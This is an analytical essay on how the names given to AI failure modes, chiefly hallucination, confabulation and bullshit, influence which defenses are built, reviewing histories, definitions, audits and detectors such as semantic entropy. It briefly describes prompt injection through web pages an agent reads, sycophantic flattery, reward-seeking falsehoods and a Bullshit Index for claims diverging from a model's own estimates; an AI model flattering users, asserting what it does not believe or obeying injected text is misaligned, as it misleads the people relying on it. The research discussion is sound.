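# How the naming of AI failure modes shapes which defenses get built

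## What a name can do to a research field, and how one could tell

AI developers and researchers have borrowed names for many of the recurring ways AI systems fail. "Hallucination", for fluent but false output, comes from psychology and medicine. "Jailbreak", for getting a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, was used earlier for removing the restrictions on locked phones. "Prompt injection", for untrusted text that overrides an application's instructions, is modeled on the name of an attack on databases. "Sycophancy", for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, is an old word for a human vice. Each name suggests what caused the fault, who is to blame and what would fix it. Companies, researchers and regulators defend against these faults with measures that include extra training, filters, tests and legal rules. It is an open question how far the names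 have influenced the choice of defenses.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and gets a neatly formatted citation to a court decision that does not exist. If the citation is a perception error, the model failed to register something it should have, and the obvious repair is to connect the chatbot to a database of real cases and check every answer against it. If the citation is a lie, the model contained the truth and output something else, so the repair is to train for honesty or to search the model's internal workings for signs that the two differ. If the citation is a guess, part of the fault lies with whoever rewarded guessing, and the repair is to change the scoring so that "I don't know" is penalized less than a wrong answer. A company could attempt all of these repairs, but they need different staff and different data, so somebody has to decide which to fund first.

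LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, reject the language of perception. They argue that a model that outputs a fictitious citation is producing a statistically likely sequence of text, not imagining or misperceiving anything. That is correct, but it does not point to a repair either, as a rough picture of the machinery shows.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

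A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every possible next piece, the probability that it comes next. Engineers call the pieces tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

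P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, and the model produces real and invented citations by the same procedure. LaCroix and colleagues' preferred description therefore covers the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and anyone who wants to fix the wrong ones also needs an explanation of what went wrong.

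The prompt is the text that goes into the model. In a commercial chatbot, it usually includes a system prompt, in which the company running the application sets out the task and the rules, followed by the user's message. Special markers show where one ends and the other begins, but the model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens.

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjust its behavior. One influential method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose the better of several answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This rewards answers that the raters approve of, which are often but not always accurate. Developers use similar training to produce refusals, which are replies that decline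 a request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon.

An agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output. The model outputs a request in an agreed format, called a tool call, and the surrounding program carries it out, for example by running a search, opening a file or sending an email. The program then adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. The text of a web page that the agent opens therefore ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the agent's instructions, which is risky if a stranger wrote the page.

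Security researchers often summarize their tests of such systems with an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. This rate depends heavily on how skilled and persistent the attackers were, so two defenses with the same rate may offer quite different protection.

### Setting a problem by naming it

Donald Schön's *Generative metaphor* (1993), an essay on social policy first published in 1979, is a standard source outside computing for the idea that a name can settle a solution in advance. Schön treated metaphor as a way to "set the problems we later try to solve". UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* summarizes his view that the hard part of social policy has more to do with setting problems than with finding the best way to solve them.

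Schön's main example was slum housing. If planners see a run-down district as a blight, a disease of the city, the remedy is medical and can extend to surgery, which means demolishing the district and rebuilding it. If they see the same district as a natural community under threat, the remedy is to protect the life already there. Laetus in Praesens' *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration* quotes Schön's term for the step from description to remedy, the "normative leap", by which people get "from facts to values, from is to ought". People seldom notice themselves making it. Schön thought the hallmark of this kind of metaphor was that what is wrong and what needs fixing seem obvious, and that a metaphor had most power while it stayed unspoken. Sternberg, Tourangeau and Nigro (1993) reported in *Metaphor, induction, and social policy* that their own separate research program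 on metaphor had led them to similar conclusions.

According to *Metaphor and planning*, an essay published by the landscape guide Gardenvisit.com, Schön quoted an American judge who compared a slum to a body with a congenital disease. The words come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berman v. Parker* (1954), a dispute over a department store in southwest Washington, D.C. The city's redevelopment agency wanted to take the store along with the surrounding neighborhood, where surveys had found 64.3% of the dwellings beyond repair. The owners objected that their building was not housing, let alone slum housing, and endangered nobody. The statute behind the project defined neither "slums" nor "blighted areas". The Court ruled against the owners, citing experts who had concluded that the area had to be planned as a whole or it would revert to slum "as though possessed of a congenital disease", and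 that removing only the offensive buildings would be "only a palliative". This makes sense within the medical framing, which treats the whole district as diseased, including its sound buildings.

The historian Pritchett (2003), in *The "Public Menace" of Blight*, traced the term through the campaigns of the 1920s to the 1940s and found that its promoters already had a policy in mind, so the case is not a clean example of a word producing a policy. The promoters included real estate interests, planners, reformers and politicians, who agreed that reviving cities required the government to take private property and hand it to private developers. The Constitution allows such takings only for "public use", and many lawyers doubted that this qualified. To win over legislatures and courts, the advocates created what Pritchett calls a "discourse of blight". The word still had effects once it was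 in use. Pritchett describes how an initially modest effort to obtain legal authority ended in wide-ranging powers of condemnation, and officials used the vague label to justify removing Black residents from parts of cities. In the area at issue in *Berman*, 97.5% of the 5,012 residents were Black.

The classic complaint about names within AI is Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). McDermott, a computer scientist, was annoyed by colleagues who labeled parts of their programs with words such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021). He advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.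 Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* extended the complaint to tests of AI. When programs outscored people on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its name, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although Mitchell argued that the test measured only a very limited version of that skill.

McDermott worried about names that mislead people about what they have already built, while Schön was concerned with what people do next. McDermott was also thinking of names for abilities, but a name for a fault can be wishful too. The word "hallucinates" implies that the system normally perceives. His exercise works easily for faults as well. If engineers called the invented citation "F0034", none of the database, the honesty training or the new scoring rule would look like the natural repair, and they would have to defend their choice with measurements.

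### Three accounts of what names do

On one account, a name influences which defenses get built because engineers adopt its framing, which makes some defenses look obvious and others hard to think of. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, defend a version of this view for human-like language in general, arguing that such terms reflect assumptions that shape which questions researchers ask and which methods they develop, sometimes to good effect. For example, the assumption that a model should reason in human language lies behind chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps and which improved results on complex tasks. The same assumption may also have drawn attention away from methods that let a model work through a problem in its internal numerical states, without converting each step into words.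 Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise hold that descriptions of AI systems influence both how people understand those systems and what roles people allow them.

Ibrahim and Cheng show, by counting papers, that human-like language is common, and they show that neglected alternatives exist, but neither finding establishes that the language caused the neglect. Chain-of-thought prompting could have spread simply because it worked and anyone could try it in a minute. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves call the terms the tip of the iceberg, with the assumptions underneath, and if they are right, changing the terms might change little.

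On a deflationary account, the technology and the available tools determine which defenses get built, and the name only records the result. A developer can retrain a language model, rewrite its system prompt, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict its tools, but can do little else. Developers will probably address any fault with some mixture of these, whatever its name. People then credit the name for a match between fault and defense that would have occurred anyway. Pritchett's history of blight supports part of this account, because clearance was on the agenda before its advocates had worked out the language to justify it.

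The third possibility is that the name determines who works on the problem. A fault with "injection" in its name sounds like work for security engineers, who will use permissions, isolation and input checks because those are their usual tools. A fault called "sycophancy" may attract people who study human judgment or who train models on human ratings. On this account, the name affects the defense indirectly, because the people who take up the problem build the kind of defense they are used to building.

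AI has early examples of names dividing communities. In *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, Abelson observed that dictionaries could barely separate "reasoning" from "inference", but that in AI two quite different traditions had each claimed one of the words. The field's own name may be another case. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop, and the term set his approach apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's program for studying feedback and control. *Artificial Intelligence*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, credits the term with helping to create a self-conscious community of researchers.

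Different accounts can be true of the same word at different times. The word "blight" did not give anyone the idea of clearing slums, but people later used it to help justify taking a department store that was not a slum. Similarly, a name may influence only where a defense came from, or only how far people later extended it.

### Four tests

All three accounts predict that names and matching defenses will appear together, so finding such a pair is little evidence for any one of them. The accounts differ in their other predictions.

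| Test | If the name steers the work | If the name only records it | If the name selects a community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: did the defense come after the name? | Yes | Often not; the defense, or the plan for it, is older | The defense is new to AI but already standard in the community that brought it |
| Stated reasons: do its designers cite the analogy? | Yes, and they argue from it to the design | They cite measurements, cost or convenience; any analogy is decoration | They cite the usual practice of their own field |
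| Renaming: did defenses change when the name did? | Yes, even with the same people and technology | No, or the defenses changed first and the name caught up | Only if the new name brought in new people |
| One failure under two names: do the two groups build different things? | Yes, even if their training and tools are alike | No | Yes, but the differences follow profession rather than wording |

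Timing is more useful for ruling out a name's influence than for confirming it. If engineers were already using a defense before a name was coined, the defense cannot have come from the name. Slum clearance, for example, predates the term "blight", so the term cannot explain where the practice came from. If the name came first, that is weak evidence that it led to the defense, because people usually name a problem before they get far with solving it. The date of the word can also mislead, since an analogy may circulate for some time before anyone names it.

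Stated reasons are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The reasoning that the Supreme Court reported in *Berman*, that the district would relapse like a patient unless the agency treated all of it, is about as explicit as such evidence gets. But researchers also write introductions after the work is finished, and an analogy on the first page may have had no part in the design. And if Schön was right that metaphors are most powerful when nobody notices them, designers influenced by a name would not mention it. Someone determined to believe the steering account could read both a citation and its absence as support, so this test should not decide a case alone.

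Renaming is the closest thing to a historical experiment on the effect of names. But a new term tends to arrive with a new product, a new attack or a new group of authors, any of which could change the defenses on its own. The useful cases are those where the name changed but the systems stayed much the same.

Comparing two groups that use different names for the same failure makes it easier to isolate the name's effect, because both groups face the same technology at the same time. Schön's two housing stories allow this kind of comparison, since they describe the same district but lead to different remedies. However, a difference between the groups could come from their professional training rather than their words. Studying one profession that uses both names, or two professions that share one, would help separate these causes. Researchers would also need to check that both groups are dealing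 with the same failure. A false citation that a model produces on every attempt may need a different repair from one that changes with each attempt, even if both have the same name.

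## Hallucination: how the word came to mean a false answer

Text researchers have called certain program errors "hallucinations" since 1982. A few years later, image researchers began using the word for output they wanted. The current meaning, a false statement in fluent prose, is closer to the text researchers' use, which described output that didn't match a document the program had just processed. Most of the standard defenses still give the model a document or check its output against one.

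### Invented matches and invented fingerprints

Tait's Cambridge dissertation of December 1982, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, described a program called Scrabble that summarized short texts by comparing them with stored predictions about familiar topics. *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, a conference abstract by Tait from the same year, gives a small example in which Jack takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" activates three stored patterns: eating in a restaurant, shopping in a supermarket and preparing a meal in a kitchen. Scrabble compares each pattern's predictions with the story and drops any pattern that has failed more often than it has succeeded. It drops the restaurant pattern after the first sentence. The kitchen pattern has one success and one failure after the second sentence,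 so it stays, but Scrabble drops it after the third, leaving only the supermarket pattern.

FRUMP, an earlier program from Yale, also matched texts to preset patterns. Tait thought it could go badly wrong because it sometimes found whatever its patterns predicted, regardless of what the text said. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, quotes Tait's name for this, "the hallucination of matches". Tait was bothered most that FRUMP gave no sign of difficulty. He wrote that "it would probably be better if the system produced no analysis at all" and if it reported that it could not process the text.

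Mjolsness's 1986 Caltech thesis, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, used the word for something desirable. Fingerprint images are noisy because sweat pores leave holes in the ridges and stray marks bridge the gaps between them, so a computer detects branches and endings that the finger does not have. To clean up these images, Mjolsness planned first to build a neural network that produced clean, fingerprint-like stripes from random input, a stage he called "hallucination", and then to adjust it so that a real print would yield a similar clean one.

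Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word similarly in "Hallucinating Faces", a paper presented in 2000 on enlarging low-resolution pictures of faces. Pearson quotes their remark that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". The method guessed each new pixel from what faces usually look like, and it was useful because the guesses were plausible. Pearson found no direct citation of Mjolsness in their work and writes that computer scientists "coined and recoined" the term, so these early uses may not form a continuous history.

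Many accounts give a later origin. The linguist Ben Zimmer, in the Wall Street Journal, pointed to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) gives Baker and Kanade's work as the earliest documented use. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) credits machine translation. Pearson read the older papers, which Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had already identified, and showed that all of these dates are too late. The correction matters because some critics suspect that the AI industry chose the word as marketing, to make an unreliable product sound like a mind. Karpathy's role at OpenAI fits that suspicion well, but a doctoral student had already used the word in 1982 to complain about a program's silent failures.

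### From translation to chatbots

Karpathy's post was about recurrent neural networks, an older kind of text generator. In one of his examples, a network produced web addresses that did not exist. The network had no document to summarize or translate, so this use of "hallucination" was already close to today's.

Translation researchers used "hallucination" more narrowly, to mean a mismatch between a translation and its source text, which a bilingual reader could detect without knowing anything about the subject. In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles described the output of neural translation systems as "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, count this as an early description of the fault. In follow-up work, Lee and colleagues studied how small changes to an input sentence could produce an unrelated translation.

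Public usage was looser. A March 2018 Wired article on AI's "hallucination problem" was about adversarial attacks, in which someone subtly changes an image, text or recording so that a system detects things that are not there. In response, Language Log's *AI hallucations* (2018) applied the name to a different fault, in which Google Translate turned random vowels and Thai keyboard-mashing into fluent sentences. These faults call for different defenses, since only one involves an attacker. A commenter who had worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri defended systems that respond to noise, because the alternative was to ignore some real commands. The post's author replied that a person would say "Huh?" or "I'm sorry, that doesn't make any sense", which was close to what Tait had wanted 36 years earlier.

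Later surveys took their vocabulary from research on automatic summarization. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues counted as a hallucination any part of a summary that the input document did not support, even if it was true. They distinguished two types. In the usual reading, an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, while an *extrinsic* one adds something that the source neither confirms nor contradicts. Later papers use these terms differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe extrinsic hallucinations as output that ignores the source. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, describe intrinsic ones as arising from internal inconsistency. According to Liu and colleagues, HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, tests for extrinsic hallucination by comparing output with the model's training data, which a reader of a summary could not do.

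Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined a hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The survey also defended borrowing the word from psychology, on the grounds that a hallucination feels like a real perception and hallucinated text seems fluent and grounded, which makes it easy to miss. This comparison describes how the output looks to a reader and doesn't address what happened inside the model.

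OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and millions of people began asking it questions without supplying any document. A definition of hallucination that mentions a "provided source" does not obviously apply to the answers they received. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers broadened "source" to include outside databases and general world knowledge, until many papers used "hallucination" for any fluent statement that was factually wrong. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of the term outside computer science before ChatGPT. Dictionary.com made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, after searches for it rose 46%.

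### One summary, two verdicts

Suppose a newspaper reports that a city will close a bridge for six months. The reporter made a mistake, because the city's records show that the closure will last eight months. The records also show that the bridge opened in 1931, which the article does not mention. A model then summarizes the article.

| Sentence in the summary | If a hallucination is anything the source does not support | If a hallucination is anything false |
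|---|---|---|
| "The bridge will close for six weeks." | Hallucination (intrinsic) | Hallucination |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | Hallucination (extrinsic) | Not a hallucination |
| "The bridge will close for six months." | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

A program that checks the summary against the article would flag the opening date and accept the reporter's mistake, while one that checks it against the city's records would do the reverse. If a developer pasted those records into the prompt, the same sentence about 1931 would stop being a hallucination under the source-based definition. Summarization researchers know this problem well, and Cao, Dong and Cheung titled a 2021 paper on it "Hallucinated but factual!".

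Liu and colleagues have a similar example. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and when asked for his address it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who tests general question answering might call it correct. Their proposed solution is to make evaluators state three things in advance: a reference world *W* that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. For an input *x* and an output *y*, let *C(y)* be the set of factual claims in the output. A function *T* then labels each claim true, false or unknown, and:

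*y* hallucinates if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C(y)*

This definition makes hidden assumptions explicit, but it does not fully cover the older definitions, although Liu and colleagues intend it to. If the newspaper article is the reference, the 1931 sentence is labeled "unknown" and so is not a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as one. An evaluator can avoid this by stipulating that the article is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their summarization example, but the disagreement is then about which reference to use.

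### Measuring without defining

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues studied how papers in natural language processing (NLP) use the word. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for work published up to April 19, 2024, found 164 papers, and kept the 103 that were about hallucination. Conversational AI was the largest group with 38 papers, followed by summarization with 16, generating text from structured data with 14, and machine translation with 12. The rest covered image and video captioning, data augmentation, and a few other tasks.

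Only 44 of the 103 papers defined hallucination, and only 29 followed an existing framework. The auditors identified eight attributes in the definitions, including fluency, confidence, contradiction of the source and conflict with real-world facts. The papers combined these attributes into 31 different frameworks. Eighty-seven of the papers measured hallucination, so at least 43 measured it without defining it.

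The measurements varied as much as the definitions. Of the papers that measured hallucination, 35.2% used statistical metrics, which score the mismatch between texts, with 25 different metrics among them. Another 26.1% used special datasets or trained models, of which the auditors counted 18. Only human judges were used in 10.2%, and 28.4% combined human judgment with statistics. If one paper reports 30% fewer hallucinations and another reports 20% fewer, a reader often cannot tell which method worked better.

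The same team surveyed researchers and practitioners and received 171 usable responses, about three-quarters of them from academia. More than 92% considered hallucination a weakness of language models, although about 12% linked it to creativity. Asked to define it in their own words, respondents produced 12 different frameworks, mostly about factual accuracy and faithfulness to the input. A small majority, 54.32%, preferred the existing word or had no alternative to offer.

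Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, covering medicine as well as computing, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. From 3,753 records, they collected 333 that defined hallucination in language models, either directly or by citing another paper. They found no consistent definition, even within a single application. Translation researchers, for example, variously described hallucinated output as fluent but irrelevant, fluent but inadequate, or abnormal and unrelated to the source.

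More recent papers still define hallucination differently. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) divides hallucinations into errors of fact, errors of faithfulness and logical fallacies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word in the false-answer sense, for "plausible yet nonfactual content". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes content that is incorrect, contradictory, or fabricated without a reliable basis.

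The most recent audit, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), examined 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. It proposes restricting the word to errors that a model states confidently, because a wrong answer with a warning attached does less damage. Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work. Lack of awareness is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

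### Supplying a source and checking against one

If a hallucination is output that no source supports, two defenses are natural: give the model a source, or compare the output with one.

Retrieval-augmented generation is the main way to supply a source. When a user asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model then predicts each token from those passages as well as the question. This makes answering the question something like summarization, so the older tests of faithfulness apply again. The model can still misread the passages or add to them, and the passages may be wrong.

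Checking methods differ in what they compare. Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE count how many words and phrases the output shares with a reference text. They are easy to compute but crude, since a summary that changes "months" to "weeks" keeps nearly all of its overlap. FActScore, from 2023, breaks an answer into small factual claims and checks each one against a knowledge base, so it needs a suitable knowledge base. Other systems use a second language model as the judge, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes. SelfCheckGPT needs no source because it has the model answer several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. Müller and colleagues point out that such a detector cannot catch a model that is consistently wrong.

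Müller and colleagues conclude from the literature that retrieval reduces hallucination without eliminating it. They cite RAGTruth, a dataset of hallucinations from systems with retrieval. They also warn that citations may increase users' trust more than they increase accuracy, because citations are far easier to display than to verify.

Kim and colleagues compared 14 detection and correction methods on factual questions. For every question that a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, along with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as recoverable. With ten paraphrases and instructions to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% persisted under every version. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty. "Recoverable" is a generous term, since the median question in that group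 was answered correctly in only 4 or 5 of the 30 paraphrases. A user who did not already know the right answer could not tell which answer to believe.

Only the methods that supplied outside knowledge made much difference to the persistent errors, where the model seems to lack the fact. Even these methods corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors that they detected and, surprisingly, did better on the recoverable ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added text often lacked the missing fact. Seven detectors that relied on signs of uncertainty missed, on average, about a third of the confident errors. When the instructions also allowed the model to say "I don't know", most of the persistent errors turned into expressions of uncertainty, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. Kim and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, so the percentages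 may not apply to the much stronger systems of late 2026. The uneven pattern is more informative than the percentages, because a single hallucination rate would not have shown it.

### Whether the word led to the defenses

The word "hallucination" could have influenced the use of retrieval as a defense, since researchers were already applying it to translation errors when Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. A year later, Kurt Shuster and colleagues reported that retrieval reduced hallucination in conversation. But checking text against a reference is older than the modern use of the word. Translation researchers had been scoring output by its overlap with human translations since the early 2000s. FEVER, a 2018 project on checking claims against Wikipedia, belongs to fact-checking. Tait's failure report, the first remedy proposed for "hallucination"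 in a text program, requires no outside source.

The stated reasons are little evidence that the metaphor guided the design. Ji and colleagues used the psychological comparison to justify the word and did not derive a repair from it. The argument that a perception error calls for a database does not work for summarization, where the source-based definition took hold, because a summarizer adds things even with the entire article in its input. The argument sounds more plausible for a chatbot answering from memory.

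Researchers never renamed this fault on a large scale, but they kept the name and changed its meaning, which is almost as useful for the comparison. When "hallucination" went from meaning "unsupported by the source" to meaning "false", the defenses still compared the output with a reference. Developers who had no source document used Wikipedia or search results. Perhaps they looked for a source because the older definition required one. A simpler explanation is that nobody can show that a statement is false without comparing it with something. Müller and colleagues note that every category in the standard taxonomies depends on a comparison between the output and a reference.

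Image researchers gave one name to both a desired result and a failure, which is a variation on the test of one failure under two names. Baker and Kanade, who enlarged images of faces, tried to improve their hallucinated pixels and had no reason to prevent them. Later, researchers who worked on image captions used "hallucination" for objects that a caption mentioned but the picture did not show. They considered this a failure because a caption is meant to be accurate, while an enlarged face only has to be plausible.

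Engineers had good reasons to build retrieval whatever false answers were called. Retrieval gives a model access to events that happened after its training, lets a company use its private files without retraining a model, and shows readers where an answer came from. These benefits would justify building it even for a model that never invented anything, so the existence of retrieval alone doesn't show that the word "hallucination" influenced which defenses were built.

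In Kim and colleagues' audit, 15% of the papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those, 11% of the total, had never tested whether rewording the question or changing the settings would fix the error. We would expect this if researchers assumed that the way to fix an unsupported answer is to supply support for it. But this is weak evidence that the name affects what researchers try first, because it amounts to only about ten papers, and retrieval specialists might have skipped the same test whatever they called the fault. The effect of professional habit is easier to see in how researchers measure hallucination. Statistical metrics were the most common choice among the papers that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited, and the familiar ones, such as ROUGE, were already routine in summarization and translation before researchers had to evaluate chatbots.

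## Confabulation, bullshit and exam scoring: rival accounts of false answers

Some critics of the word "hallucination" would replace it with "confabulation", and others with "bullshit". Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech kept "hallucination" but argued that models give false answers because tests reward guessing. These accounts explain false answers differently, but they don't always lead to different defenses.

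### Confabulation as a diagnosis

In neurology, confabulation is a symptom of some memory disorders. A patient who cannot remember yesterday might describe in detail a lunch that never happened, without meaning to deceive anyone. Supporters of the term argue that a language model has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, but it does fill gaps in what it learned with plausible material. One objection is that patients confabulate because ordinary remembering has broken down, whereas a model produces true and false answers by the same procedure. The word also describes a human symptom, so it keeps the comparison with people that critics dislike in "hallucination".

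The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists confabulation among twelve risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The category also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to machines.

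NIST's guidance is voluntary, and the actions it recommends against confabulation are mostly good general practice. It suggests that organizations check the sources and citations in a system's output, set minimum performance levels for release, and avoid drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. None of this depends on a comparison with memory loss, and a company worried about "hallucinations" would do the same things. By the renaming test, this is evidence against the steering account, but only weak evidence, because such general advice would suit almost any name.

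In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues kept "hallucination" as the broad term and reserved "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, when they gave a model identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats because its training data were wrong, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They thought it unhelpful to group faults with such different causes under one name.

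### Measuring disagreement between answers

This narrow definition suggests a way to detect arbitrary wrong answers. If an answer is arbitrary, asking again will probably produce a different one. But a model can also word the same answer in many ways, so software that compares wording would count differences in phrasing as uncertainty.

Semantic entropy is a measure of disagreement in meaning. The software first has the model answer the same question several times; Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main tests. It then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a specialized program decides. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread over several possibilities. In the simplest version, which works even when a company does not reveal its model's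 probabilities, *p(g)* is the share of answers in group *g*, and:

*H* = −Σ *p(g)* log₂ *p(g)*

*H* is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the correct year is 1931.

| Ten answers from the model | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy, in bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931", phrased ten different ways | 10 | 0 | Correct, no warning |
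| Five say 1931, three say 1929, two say 1934 | 5, 3, 2 | 1.49 | Warning |
| All say 1913 | 10 | 0 | Wrong, no warning |
| Six say "1931", four say "May 1931" | 6, 4 | 0.97 | Correct, possible false alarm |

The second row's entropy is −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, or about 1.49 bits when the terms are added before rounding. A measure that treated every phrasing in the first row as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, a strong warning about a correct answer.

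The last row contains a false alarm because the software puts "May 1931" and "1931" in different groups when the first implies the second but not the reverse. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem with a question about the launch of a British television service, where some answers gave the exact date and others only the year. The third row is more serious because semantic entropy, like SelfCheckGPT, cannot catch a consistent error, and a user may take the absence of a warning to mean that the answer is reliable.

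They tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The main score was the probability that the detector would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The scores cover every kind of wrong answer, including consistent errors, so they probably understate how well the method detects confabulations in the narrow sense. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and stronger models may have a different mix of arbitrary and consistent errors.

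Biographies required an extra step, because a model may mention someone's family in one version and career in the next without being uncertain about either. The software split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method outperformed asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

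The definition clearly shaped this detector, but the word "confabulation" may have contributed little. SelfCheckGPT had already compared repeated answers without using the word, and not all later users adopted it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical systems, but describes it as a way to flag "likely hallucinations". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* does use "confabulation", for answers that vary because the model lacks the knowledge to support them.

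The broad and narrow meanings of "confabulation" could mislead a buyer. A product that detects confabulations as Farquhar and colleagues define them may miss many of the errors that NIST calls by the same name.

### Bullshit as indifference to truth

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the medical terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" because both suggest that something unusual happens when a chatbot is wrong. They argued that ChatGPT produces all its text without regard for truth, and that its designers built it to imitate statements of fact. They also warned that the wrong metaphor could mislead policymakers and the public, and encourage specialists to try fixes that won't work.

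The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his explanation that a liar misrepresents the facts, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say something true. Hicks and his coauthors distinguished "hard" bullshit, which intentionally misleads an audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. The soft version is much easier to apply to a chatbot because it doesn't require a hidden motive.

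*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply posted on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's concept does not apply to a system that is not an agent. This objection is strong against calling a model a hard bullshitter but weaker against the soft version, which requires only indifference to the truth, although "indifference" normally describes someone who could have cared. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu avoided the problem by attributing the intent to a model's designers. None of these arguments settles how to reduce false answers, and the soft version covers a chatbot's correct answers as well as its errors.

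Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into something measurable. They replaced the question of whether a model has beliefs with a comparison between two of its outputs. The first is *p*, the probability the model gives to a statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. The second is *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is:

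BI = 1 − |*r(p, y)*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's claims and its own estimates across many statements. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the estimates, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

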